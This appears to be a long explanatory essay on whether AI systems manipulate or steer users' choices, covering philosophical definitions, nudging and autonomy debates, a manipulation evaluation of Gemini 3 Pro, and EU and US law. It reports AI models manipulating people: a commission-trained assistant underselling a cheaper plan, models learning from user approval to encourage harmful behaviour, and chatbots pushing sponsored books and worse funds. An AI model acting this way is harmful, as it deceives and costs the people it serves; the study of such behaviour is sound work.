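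Four of the five accounts count the phone assistant's influence as manipulation, or probably do, but they disagree when the details change. Suppose the assistant told her about the commission and its instructions. The influence would no longer be hidden, so Susser and colleagues would have much less reason to call it manipulation. On Noggle's account, it would still be manipulation if she went on worrying about the 10 GB limit. Noggle's account identifies the problem better here, because disclosure can remove the secrecy and leave the faulty belief in place, as with the investors who knew about the bank's interest.

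The accounts also differ when the outcome is good. Suppose the assistant used equally misleading descriptions to sell her the $18 plan. The philosopher Anne Barnhill once defined manipulation partly as influence that typically isn't in the person's interest, which would probably exclude this case. Sunstein objects that someone can be manipulated into buying a car and end up enjoying it. The objection is persuasive, because the customer could be happy with the plan and still complain about how the assistant treated her.

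### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Susser and colleagues count influence as manipulation only if it is intentional, and it isn't obvious that a language model has intentions. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) lists four features that a definition of manipulation might include: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. To find such incentives, researchers can draw a diagram of causes and effects and look for a path from the system's actions to its reward that passes through a person's beliefs or behaviour. For example, when an assistant is trained on commissions, its description of the $18 plan affects what the customer believes about the plan, which affects what she buys and therefore the reward. A system with such an incentive may still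 not manipulate anyone, since it may never learn the behaviour that would increase its reward. A model can also pick up manipulative language without any incentive, by imitating text from the internet.

Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They stress that they are not making a claim about machine minds. One possible test is to change which sales tactics work and see whether the system adapts. Researchers could give the phone assistant simulated customers who don't care about data limits but respond to warnings about poor coverage. If it switched to those warnings and kept selling the $35 plan, the underselling would look like a means to an end rather than an accident of wording.

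There is no generally accepted test for whether an AI system has intent, so it is awkward to require intent in a definition of manipulation. But dropping the requirement might make the definition too broad. For example, it could cover a system that tries many tactics during training, uses a harmful one once by chance, and never repeats it.

Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. They argue that if people know about an influence and agree to it, they are being persuaded, and if they know and don't agree, they are being coerced. That division seems too neat. A nagged parent, for example, knows what is happening and doesn't welcome it, but could still reasonably refuse, so this isn't coercion in the usual sense.

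Harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. The assistant cost the phone customer $408 compared with an honest one, but it cost her nothing if she would have bought the $35 plan without it. Counting all intentional influence as manipulation, harmful or not, would be worse, because it would include a tutoring system that chooses maths exercises to improve students' knowledge.

### Who is the manipulator?

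Whether or not a machine can manipulate, people chose its instructions and training. Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible even when a system's behaviour is hard to predict. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests several places to look for the intention a machine may lack, including the designers' aims, the product's purpose and the user's intention. One could also ask whether someone could have foreseen the effects, as courts do in negligence cases.

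The philosopher Marcia Baron has a less demanding standard for human manipulators, and the phone operator meets it. In her view, people can manipulate without realising it if they are pursuing some aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. The operator wants to sell the $35 plan, tells the assistant to favour it and doesn't check what the assistant then says. The operator never ordered any underselling, but that is a poor excuse, especially if it could read transcripts of the conversations.

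Sometimes the developer is more plausibly responsible than the operator. Williams and colleagues trained a model on simulated users' approval, and it learned to encourage harmful behaviour without any operator's instructions. Now that such results are public, a developer that trains a chatbot on approval alone can't easily claim that the danger was unforeseeable.

In other cases there may be no single person to blame. In a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's book, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt argue that manipulation by online systems designed to maximise engagement emerges from a whole arrangement, somewhat like collective action, and can't be traced to any one person's intentions. In another chapter, Jessica Pepp and colleagues consider whether people could speak of machines "as if" they manipulated, even if they don't literally do so.

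A middle position is to ask whether the influence is accidental. Cardiff University's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* focuses on non-accidental influence, which can come from recommender systems and generative AI. An assistant that has learned which pitch sells the $35 plan doesn't use it by accident, even if nobody chose that pitch. Klenk's account extends to this case, because a system trained only on sales chooses its words without any check on whether they give the customer good reasons. People can then describe the influence as manipulation and decide separately whether the operator, the developer or both should be held responsible.

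### Turning a definition into a measurement

Barnhill has suggested that identifying which features of an influence worry people may be more useful than agreeing on a definition of manipulation. Researchers who test AI systems also have to identify specific features, because they need something they can count.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind define manipulation as influence that deliberately gets around or weakens a person's ability to reason. They distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm lies in how the influence works, so it occurs even if the person isn't persuaded. Outcome harm occurs if the person also ends up believing or doing something against their own interests. If the phone assistant misled the customer into choosing the $18 plan, there would be process harm but no outcome harm.

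The company's own announcement, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), describes harmful manipulation as tricking people into harmful choices, which would exclude that case. Some legal definitions, covered in a later section, also depend on the outcome.

The researchers measured process harm by counting eight kinds of manipulative cue in the model's replies: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, hostility towards an out-group, false promises, pressure to conform, false urgency or scarcity, attempts to make people doubt their own perception, and attempts to make them doubt the people and institutions around them. They used changes in people's beliefs and behaviour as a proxy for outcome harm.

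Nine studies with 10,101 people in total covered public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants used a scale from 0 to 100 to show, for example, how far they supported a policy or which of two invented supplements they preferred. About a third then read static cards that argued mainly for one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns. In one version, the model had a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructions not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. In the other, it also had instructions to use manipulative cues.

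In the policy conversations, the only ones in which the researchers counted cues, 30.3% of replies contained at least one when the model was instructed to use them, and 8.8% did when it had only a covert goal. The 8.8% rate is more worrying for ordinary assistants, because an operator could set such a goal without thinking of it as manipulation. The same analysis of conversations with simulated users found cues more than twice as often, at 64.5% and 22.3%, so tests without real people may be a poor guide to these rates.

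The next table shows how many people switched to the side the model or cards promoted, among those who started on the opposite side.

| Subject | Static cards | Model with a covert goal | Model told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In the policy studies, replies with cues were more than three times as common when the model was instructed to use them, but the share of people who switched sides rose by only about 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The instructions did make a clear difference in health, and they also helped in finance among people who already leaned towards the model's side or had no preference. The researchers didn't count cues in those two subjects, so it isn't certain that the cues were responsible.

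People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so in conversations with hostility towards an out-group or attempts to cast doubt on outside sources. These are only correlations, and the model may have used fear or guilt when someone was already resisting. No individual cue was significantly linked to what people did afterwards.

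Actions also changed less than beliefs. In the policy studies, 34% of those who read the cards signed a petition for the side the cards had promoted, compared with 39% and 40% in the two groups that talked to the model. In finance, the model made people more likely to stake a small bonus on their chosen investments, but in health it did not significantly affect either of the actions tested. Results also varied by country, mostly between India and the other two countries.

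The gap between the model and the cards includes the effect of ordinary persuasion, because a conversation can answer questions, correct misunderstandings and offer more arguments than six cards can. It therefore doesn't isolate the effect of manipulation, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy". A better comparison would be with the same model arguing openly for the same side, without manipulative cues. The cards also differed between subjects. The health cards took the form of reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain why the model did so poorly on that subject.

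The experiments don't show that anyone was worse off either. The researchers couldn't ethically cause serious harm, and neither side of a policy debate was objectively wrong. The investment experiment by Greubel and colleagues is better evidence of outcome harm, because one fund always paid less.

The eight cues also miss some manipulation. The phone assistant could undersell the $18 plan in every conversation without using any of them, so it would get a perfect score for process harm, even though this is manipulation under most of the accounts. To detect it, researchers would have to compare how the assistant describes each plan with what the customer needs. The experiment on sponsored books came closer to this by comparing what the chatbots said about sponsored and unsponsored titles, and it found clear underselling.

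## Autonomy, power and the case for steering

Suppose the phone assistant earned no commission and used all the information it had about the customer to get her onto the $18 plan. It would put that plan first, explain that its 10 GB limit is well above what she uses, and fill in the application for her. Under most of the accounts in the previous section, this would not be manipulation. Some philosophers would still object, either because she hardly made the choice herself or because nobody could stop the company from giving the assistant a different aim tomorrow. Others think she has nothing to complain about and would like more assistants to work this way.

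### The defence of nudging

Thaler and Sunstein defend nudges on three grounds. Choice architecture is unavoidable, so designers may as well make it helpful. Nudges leave every option open. They are also meant to make people better off "as judged by themselves", so the person being nudged, not the designer, decides what counts as success.

On the first point, Sunstein argues in *Nudging and choice architecture ethical considerations* that objecting to nudging in general is pointless, because customs, markets and even the weather nudge people. The insurance company, for instance, had to do something with new hires who never returned a form, and leaving them out of the pension plan was also a default. The company could have made everyone choose, but Sunstein (2017) points out in *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic* that people often don't want to choose, and that forcing them to overrides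 their wishes. For example, the phone customer who says "just sort it out" would not want to choose from a table of forty plans.

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), the philosopher Philipp Koralus thinks this proves less than it seems to. Every city has a layout, but many old cities grew street by street without a planner. Calling every layout "urban planning" would hide the difference between planned and unplanned cities, just as calling the weather a nudge hides the difference between designed and undesigned influences. Koralus adds that for many choices, a wide range of presentations leads to about the same result. Designers who don't want to push people either way can often pick one of those.

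The distinction matters for AI because an assistant has to mention some plan first, but it doesn't have to learn which order sells the most $35 contracts. Sunstein allows for this point, saying that people can reasonably object to particular nudges.

The second ground is weaker for AI assistants than for pension forms. Employees who disliked the 3% rate could see the other rates on the same form. If an assistant never mentions the $18 plan, customers are still free to buy it, but that freedom is of little use to those who don't know the plan exists.

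### Choice engines

Sunstein thinks AI strengthens the case for nudging. His *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) proposes "choice engines", AI tools that help people choose when they lack information or have biases that later leave them with less money, worse health or less time. The Regulatory Review's *Harnessing AI to Combat Climate Change* describes one that recommends a car based on the buyer's priorities. If the buyer has no interest in electric cars, it suggests a petrol car that uses relatively little fuel.

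Such an engine could fix a weakness of older nudges, which treat everyone alike. Sunstein (2024) gives the example of home energy reports, which are meant to help households save energy and money. Some people would pay not to receive the reports, so sending them only to people who want and benefit from them could do more good. Koralus cites similar research on warning labels for sugary drinks. The labels had little effect on people with poor self-control, who needed them most, and more effect on people who didn't have that problem and disliked the labels.

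Koralus then uses the example to challenge choice engines, asking who would buy an AI agent that shows them gruesome warnings they dislike. Some people would, since people already pay for apps that lock them out of their own phones. But if most wouldn't, someone else has to make the engine show the warnings, and the engine is then no longer simply the customer's agent. Sunstein's proposal allows for this, since the law might require choice engines. In *Brave new world?*, Sunstein adds that the engines might nudge or even require people to consider costs to others. Reducing pollution may be a good reason to do that, but it is different from making the buyer better off by the buyer's own standards.

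Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, concedes that self-interested or badly informed people could use choice engines to exploit the biases the engines are supposed to correct, and calls for legal safeguards. The difference between a good engine and a bad one can be very small. In the earlier example of an assistant trained on commissions, a slightly different weight on the customer's losses reversed its advice.

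### Nudges that give reasons

In 2019 the philosopher Neil Levy defended nudges differently, arguing that many of them work by giving people reasons. A default can serve as an implicit recommendation from whoever set it. A doctor who quotes an operation's survival rate instead of its mortality rate may be hinting that the operation is a good idea. People can't investigate everything themselves, so following such hints is often rational, and a nudge of this kind doesn't bypass their reason.

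This fits what Madrian and Shea suspected about the pension plan, where many employees seem to have taken the 3% default for advice. It was bad advice for those who would otherwise have saved more, so a nudge can give someone a reason and still mislead them. When an assistant puts a plan first, a customer will naturally assume that the plan suits her best. She has a good reason to pick it if the assistant ranks plans by how well they suit her, but she would wrongly draw the same conclusion if it ranked them by commission, because she couldn't tell the difference from the list.

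Levy's argument therefore supports steering when a presentation means what people take it to mean. It gives less support to a system that finds its methods by trial and error. The AI adversary got players to prefer one of two squares by controlling when each square gave a reward, and that timing was not a sincere recommendation.

### Whether the choice is still one's own

To be autonomous is, roughly, to govern oneself. In 1991 the philosopher John Christman proposed that whether a desire is a person's own depends on how it came about. It is their own only if they didn't resist the process that produced it, or wouldn't have resisted if they had paid attention to it. On this view, the causes of people's desires have to be ones they could examine and accept, even if they never examine them.

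The phone customer would probably be happy to learn that the assistant put the $18 plan first because she uses only 6 GB a month. She might be less happy if it filled in the application because it had recorded that she tends to accept whatever she is offered first. The plan is the same in both cases, but only the second explanation gives her a reason to feel that the assistant steered her instead of helping her. If the system learns from millions of conversations, she may be unable to find out which explanation is true, and the company may not know either.

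A standard of autonomy that ruled out every unexamined influence would leave nobody autonomous. As Sunstein could point out, even a sunny day affects people's choices without their examining it. But some AI systems, unlike sunshine, have an objective and change their approach when someone hesitates. The autonomy objection is most convincing against such systems when they can't explain what they did. It would be much weaker against an assistant that could accurately explain why it ranked the plans as it did.

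*Brave New Nudge*, a reply to *Liberal AI* from the Cosmos Institute, which funds technologists, objects even to a choice engine that works perfectly. It distinguishes agency, the ability to get what one wants, from autonomy, which it defines as using one's own judgment to decide what to want. Sunstein draws on John Stuart Mill's argument that people should choose for themselves because they know their own circumstances best. That argument weakens if an AI system comes to know those circumstances better than they do. But Mill also compared judgment to a muscle that grows only through use. Someone who accepts an engine's good advice for ten years can still refuse it, but may no longer be able to tell when they should. They would then be easy to exploit if the engine's aims changed.

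As evidence, the Cosmos Institute cites an experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, published in 2025. High-school students who practised with ChatGPT did 48% better on the practice problems, then 17% worse in an exam without it. A version designed to give hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. This suggests that people can learn less when an AI system does the work, and that the loss depends on the system's design. But the students were supposed to be learning mathematics, and the experiment doesn't show what years of good recommendations do to someone's ability to choose.

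How much a person loses also depends on which ability is at stake. The phone customer loses little if she never learns to compare data limits, but she would lose more if she could no longer decide what job to take or whom to vote for without asking an AI. The Cosmos Institute worries about people who hand over all their significant decisions, and it expects those with weaker habits of deliberation to do so most.

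### Better by whose lights?

Thaler and Sunstein's standard, that people should be better off as they themselves judge, is easiest to apply when preferences stay the same. Suppose the phone customer would now pay only $2 a month extra for unlimited data. The $35 plan costs $17 a month more than the $18 plan, so she would judge herself $15 a month worse off with it. Over the next year, the assistant keeps recommending films to watch on the train, and by the end she would pay $20 a month extra for unlimited data. She would then judge herself $3 a month better off with the $35 plan.

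When a system changes someone's preferences, its recommendations could be judged by the earlier preferences or the later ones. If the earlier ones count, nobody could benefit from acquiring a new taste, but if the later ones count, a system can make its recommendations correct by changing the person. Lazar cites research suggesting that recommender systems based on reinforcement learning will tend to shape people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. A satisfaction survey wouldn't reveal this, because the customers really would be satisfied.

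In a 2018 paper, Sunstein accepted that the standard is harder to apply when people have no clear preference beforehand or when the nudge itself changes what they want. One possible solution is to ask what people would choose if they were well informed and free from bias, but somebody has to decide what counts as a bias. Wanting an unlimited phone plan, for example, could be a mistake about one's data use or a reasonable wish not to think about it. The Cosmos Institute points out that a choice engine would have to settle such questions, and that the person using it might gradually come to want whatever the engine treats as rational.

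The standard still gives a clear answer when a plan is cheaper and better in every way the customer cares about, or when she asks for help with a change she already wants, such as spending less. It doesn't when the system has produced the preference that it then satisfies. A company could check for this by withholding recommendations from a random group of users. If that group's tastes differed from other users' after a year, the company couldn't use satisfaction as proof that the recommendations had helped.

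### Power that nobody abuses

A choice can go well and still depend too much on someone else's goodwill. Republican political philosophers (the name is unrelated to the American party) illustrate this with a slave whose kindly master never interferes but could at any time. Philip Pettit, the best-known contemporary republican, argues that the slave is still unfree, because what the slave may do depends on the master's unchecked will. Pettit calls this domination.

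The company behind the honest phone assistant has a milder kind of power. It could change the ranking overnight, and the customer might never find out. A republican can object that only the company's own scruples stop it from misleading her whenever it likes, without claiming that recommending the $18 plan interferes with her freedom. Better advice doesn't remove that power, but an outside auditor or an enforceable duty to act in her interest might.

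Lazar shares the concern about power but prefers not to use the republican idea of freedom. Lazar thinks that removing every chance of interference is neither possible nor desirable, and that the word "domination" combines several values that are clearer when separated. The first point seems right, since anyone who relies on a doctor gives the doctor a chance to deceive them. Still, patients can complain to a licensing body or sue, and republicans would say that such checks make the doctor's power tolerable. But users of an AI assistant often don't know enough to complain.

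How much the company dominates her also depends on how easily she can leave. It has little power over her if she can quickly switch to any of three honest competitors. But she loses a lot by switching if the assistant has years of her conversations and she can't take them with her.

### Lazar's three tests

Lazar asks what people with power over others use it for, how they use it, and what right they have to hold it. Using power for good ends isn't enough to justify it. If one person decides what is good for three others, and the three can't challenge the decision, they are still exposed to that person's mistakes, rank below that person, and have no say in how the group lives together. Lazar allows exceptions for grave emergencies.

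A private company might own a general-purpose assistant that advises a hundred million people. The first test is whether the assistant pursues the right goal. An honest assistant passes when people ask about phone plans, because it aims to find each person the plan that suits them. The right goal is harder to identify when they ask about diets, careers or elections, because people disagree about what makes such advice good.

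The second test concerns procedure. Lazar lists five things that people should have whatever form power takes:

- authorship, meaning some influence over the rules
- transparency about what the rules are and who applies them
- consistency in applying them
- a way to hold those in charge to account
- a realistic chance to resist

Most assistants would do badly here. Users don't vote on how an assistant ranks phone plans, and they rarely see the operator's instructions. Consistency is hard even to define when everyone gets a different answer. One workable definition would be that people with the same needs get equally good advice. The models that recommended expensive flights more often to wealthier customers would not meet it.

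Lazar's third test is that authority must come from the people subject to the power, through democratic procedures. Lazar gives the example of Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Its rulings often seem reasonable and its procedures careful, but it fails the test because its role comes only from the company's decision to create it. A privately run AI assistant used by millions would fail for the same reason, however good its advice.

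A bookshop needs no mandate from voters to choose its window display, and Lazar allows for such cases because some people properly have the authority to decide within their own domain. The strict version of the tests applies to governing, which Lazar defines as setting, applying and enforcing the basic norms of an institution or community. A sales chatbot on one carrier's website doesn't govern anybody. But private companies become harder to compare to bookshops as people come to depend on them. If most people found their carrier through a single assistant, for example, its ranking would in effect set the terms on which carriers compete.

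Lazar thinks general chatbots already govern their users in one respect, because they determine what people can use them for. The company shares this power with the model, which has to interpret the company's principles. Lazar concludes that "aligning" models with human values addresses at most the first test, since companies choose the values themselves.

Two obvious replies are that people consent to using an assistant and can leave if they dislike it. MacInnes, in *Algorithms and the justification of power*, reports that Lazar answered in a seminar that most people can no longer reasonably go without such systems, and that those who do are still affected by what the systems do to everyone else. Lazar also denies that competition solves the problem. If a bad company's conduct is acceptable because people could go to a better one, the better company is in effect subsidising that conduct.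 This argument seems too strict for phone plans, where a good alternative protects customers. It is more convincing for elections, because a voter who switches to a fairer assistant still lives under the government that other people's assistants helped to elect.

### Asking questions instead

Koralus describes a dilemma. People who refuse AI help may be unable to keep up with the number of decisions modern life requires, while people who accept it may end up with "autocomplete for life". AI nudging doesn't resolve the dilemma, for two main reasons.

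First, personalised nudges are hard for a community to discuss. People can argue about whether a health warning should be there if they all see it, but they lack that common experience when each person gets a different one. Koralus suggests that a general notice that an assistant may contain nudges would be as useless as the cookie banners on European websites.

Second, societies learn from people trying different things. Markets and science have little central control, and they correct many of their mistakes through the separate decisions of many people. A nudge depends on somebody's current view of what is good for people. Koralus returns to pension defaults, which often put savings into index funds. This may suit most savers today, but some economists worry that a mass move into these funds could make the financial system less stable. People who have never had to think about their pensions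 will also find it harder to adapt if conditions change.

Koralus would rather have AI agents behave like a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure students consider the important questions but lets them reach their own answers. The aim is "erotetic equilibrium", a term Koralus takes from the Greek word for questioning. A judgment is in equilibrium if the person would keep it after considering the other relevant questions. Koralus gives the example of someone in a hurry who would normally order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby. A banner showing what is most popular that day makes them afraid of missing out, so they order something else, a choice they wouldn't stand by if they thought about it.

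An assistant of this kind might ask the phone customer how much data she used last month and whether she would mind a two-year contract. She could then work out for herself that 10 GB is enough. But the assistant could also ask whether she has ever run out of data on a trip, which would remind her of the one time she did. Koralus recognises that people can phrase manipulation as questions, and therefore says that the agent must itself be trying to find the truth. Koralus also says that users should own their agents, keep their conversations private and be able to choose between sets of questions that different communities have developed.

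These conditions matter more than whether the agent asks questions. Somebody has to decide which question comes first, so some choice architecture remains. Still, a customer who answers questions contributes facts and priorities that a ready-made recommendation might have ignored. The hints in Bastani's experiment offer some indirect support, but Koralus presents no trial of such an agent. Questions also take time, and this customer would pay $50 to avoid an evening of comparing plans. She might find three well-chosen questions worthwhile, but not thirty. It is also unclear who would fund an assistant that earns no commission.

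### How strong is the influence?

Koralus warns that nudging with AI could turn into "soft totalitarianism", but argues that many framing effects are weak or hard to find. Both can be true only if scale, personalisation or conversation makes the influence much stronger than it used to be.

Some political philosophers doubted this when the main concern was targeted advertising. They argued that influence wrongs a person more seriously if it is likely to succeed and leads to a much worse choice. Targeted adverts rarely changed what any one person did, and they seemed to matter least when the stakes were high. The advertising platforms' huge revenues didn't prove that targeting worked, because advertisers would pay to reach so many people even if it added nothing. *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* also rejects the idea that people have little or no control over such influence. It looks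 for the harm in what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value collapse, in which people's values become narrower and they stop noticing what they are missing.

The same sceptics still saw a serious problem for society as a whole. Suppose an assistant with ten million users raises each user's chance of buying the $35 plan by one percentage point. The average user loses only about $4 over two years, but 100,000 more people buy the plan, the operator earns $10 million in commissions and users lose about $41 million in total. In a close election, an equally small effect could decide who governs. People can also become less willing to reason with other voters if they merely believe those voters are under someone's control.

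The sceptics still look right about tailoring, which added very little in the largest study of political persuasion. But newer experiments on conversation suggest they may have underestimated how much one person can be swayed. Chatbots told to persuade people more than doubled the share who chose sponsored books, and a chatbot promoting the worse of two funds nearly halved the share who picked the better one. An advert interrupts people who are usually trying to do something else, whereas people go to an assistant for advice and often rely on it to tell them their options.

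It is less clear whether high stakes protect people. The physicians who made harmful decisions with a malicious AI were working on anonymised cases, and the book and fund experiments involved only small sums. None of these experiments followed people as they chose a real mortgage or decided how to vote, with weeks to think and friends to consult. So results from advertising are no longer a good reason to assume the influence is weak, but nobody knows how much of the effect in experiments carries over to important decisions.

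### Where the sides really part

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing an assistant with different alternatives. Sunstein mostly compares a choice engine with people choosing alone, who lack information and make predictable mistakes. By that standard even a flawed engine may help, as Gemini's voting advice did for many Germans. Koralus compares the assistant with a different AI system that people could have had. Someone who accepts both comparisons can consistently believe that an assistant improves people's choices and that its makers should have built it differently.

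The sides also disagree about whether choosing has value apart from its results. If it does, the customer loses something when a reliable assistant picks her phone plan, her diet and her career, even if every pick is right. Most people would probably answer differently for a phone plan and a career, which suggests that what to delegate should depend on the type of decision. The Cosmos Institute would reply that judgment about careers depends on practice with smaller choices. Researchers could test that by giving some people an assistant that recommends and others one that asks questions, then taking both away after a year and comparing how well the two groups decide.

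No experiment could settle the dispute about power. Suppose the honest assistant finds every customer the right phone plan for ten years, while its owner remains free to change the ranking at any time without telling anyone. A defender of choice engines can point to that record, but a republican would say the customers were lucky that the owner didn't use this power against them.

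## Laws on AI that steers choices

The law limits how the owner of that assistant can change the ranking. Consumer laws in most countries forbid businesses from deceiving their customers, whether through a salesman or a chatbot. The European Union has also banned some manipulation by AI, but only where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Whether less harmful steering is legal depends mostly on laws written before today's chatbots existed.

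### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, bans certain practices. Two of these bans concern steering, and both have applied since 2 February 2025. The first, Article 5(1)(a), covers manipulation. According to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, a system breaks this ban only if it meets all of several conditions.

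The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation applies only to AI systems that use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the first proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and that amendments from the European Parliament added the other two. Without those amendments, the ban would have missed nearly all the steering in the experiments on chatbots. The Act's preamble also mentions techniques that people notice but can't resist, so telling people about a technique doesn't automatically make it legal.

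The Future of Privacy Forum says the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, although the word "purposefully" suggests otherwise. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain that a system can pick up manipulative techniques from its training data, or learn them because they win approval from the people rating its answers. The second route resembles what happened with Williams and colleagues' simulated users.

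The technique must also have the aim or effect of "materially distorting" people's behaviour. It must do so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to one they would not otherwise have made. An experiment can show such a change by comparing groups, but a regulator with a single complaint can't observe what the customer would have bought from an honest assistant. The guidelines call for a plausible causal link between the technique and the behaviour.

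Finally, the decision must cause significant harm, or be reasonably likely to. The guidelines include physical, psychological and financial harm. Whether harm is significant depends on how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, whether it builds up over time, and whether it can be reversed. Nobody has to intend the harm. For example, the guidelines describe a well-being chatbot meant to keep people healthy that exploits their weaknesses and pushes some of them into dangerous amounts of exercise.

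The phone customer's loss of $408 over two years might count as significant for someone who can barely pay the rent, but probably not for someone with comfortable savings.

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". The system must distort behaviour and cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm, but it doesn't have to use a manipulative technique or impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The models that suggested payday lenders to a customer in financial trouble come closer to breaking this ban than those that recommended expensive flights.

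Pingen (2025) reports that fines for breaking Article 5 can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's annual worldwide turnover. Authorities have been able to impose them since August 2025, but no fine for either kind of steering appears to have been made public yet. The guidelines aren't binding, so companies won't know exactly what "significant harm" means until courts rule on it.

### EU rules that apply to smaller harms

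The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, covers far more of the steering that shoppers encounter. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the directive, describes the directive as a general safety net that applies to any trader selling to consumers in the EU, wherever they are based. The directive forbids traders to make false or misleading claims, omit important information or sell aggressively. It also bans any practice that falls short of professional standards and materially distorts the average consumer's behaviour.

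A practice can breach the directive without any consumer losing money if it is likely to make the average consumer take a "transactional decision", such as buying a product, that they would not have taken otherwise. The directive also blacklists some practices as always unfair, so a regulator needn't prove that they affect consumers. One is showing search results without clearly disclosing that someone paid for a product's place in the ranking.

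Framing is harder to challenge. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about Compass Banca, an Italian lender that had offered customers personal loans and unrelated insurance at the same time. The court accepted that cognitive biases can impair the average consumer's decisions, but held that presenting the two products together is not always unfair. A regulator therefore has to show why a particular offer was unfair.

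Article 25 of the Digital Services Act is closer to a ban on manipulation itself. It forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million under the Act, partly because anyone could buy the blue checkmark that used to mean X had verified an account.

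Article 25 has two large gaps, though. It covers only online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, that store information from their users and make it public, so it probably doesn't cover a chatbot that answers one person in private. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out that Article 25 also excludes anything already covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. This exclusion removes most of the steering that people encounter while shopping.

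Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions made for people. It gives them a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is an automatic refusal of credit. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. A company therefore can't avoid the rule just by having another firm make the final decision.

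When the phone assistant recommends a plan, Article 22 of the GDPR almost certainly doesn't apply, because the customer decides. If an agent signs the contract, the decision has legal effects. But the article allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person or that the person has explicitly agreed to, and a customer who delegates will often fall under one of these exceptions. She would then have the right to obtain human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would make it easier for companies to rely on the contract exception.

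### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed turning the 2005 directive into a regulation, which would apply directly in all 27 member states instead of through national laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have yet to take positions. If adopted, the rules would apply a year after entering into force, so they are unlikely to affect anyone before 2028.

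Article 10 of the proposal would forbid any trader to run an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes, the wording comes from the Digital Services Act, but the ban would no longer be limited to platforms. It would also apply whether or not the harm is significant.

The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act would ban ten "dark patterns", or manipulative design tricks, in all circumstances. These include creating an impression of scarcity, presenting a refusal as the wrong choice, and making a highlighted option look like the only one, Dolejš reports in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act* in the Czech magazine CIOtrends. The Commission could add more patterns without a new law. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this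 power but think it should cover the whole list of banned practices, including offline ones.

The rules on personalisation are narrower. A trader could not use profiling to set prices in a way likely to cause harm if it knew "with reasonable certainty" that the customer was a minor or vulnerable, but it would not have to collect extra data to find out. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a general ban on personalised adverts that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but the proposal leaves it out, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes. Whether tailored pitches are legal would therefore depend largely on what courts consider manipulative under Article 10.

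The proposal would also create the EU's first rules for AI agents that make contracts for consumers. Before using an agent for the first time, consumers would have to choose whether to approve every contract, only some kinds (those above a certain price, for example), or none. They couldn't leave a default in place, and they could change their choice at any time. An agent that asked for approval would first have to show the price and the seller's identity. Dolejš cites the law firm Bristows, which thinks these rules could apply even to simple shopping tools that follow fixed instructions. A duty to provide information is meant to prevent "double agents" that secretly serve a seller as well as the consumer.

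In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026), Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign network European Digital Rights, welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it still leaves too much work to users. The choice between three levels of approval illustrates the problem, since even approving every contract wouldn't help a phone customer whose agent never mentions the $18 plan.

### The United States

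The United States has no federal law on manipulation by AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh.

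Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement, an injury can be substantial if it does a small harm to a large number of people. Scale is also a factor in the European guidelines, but no court has yet decided how far small losses can be added together under the AI Act.

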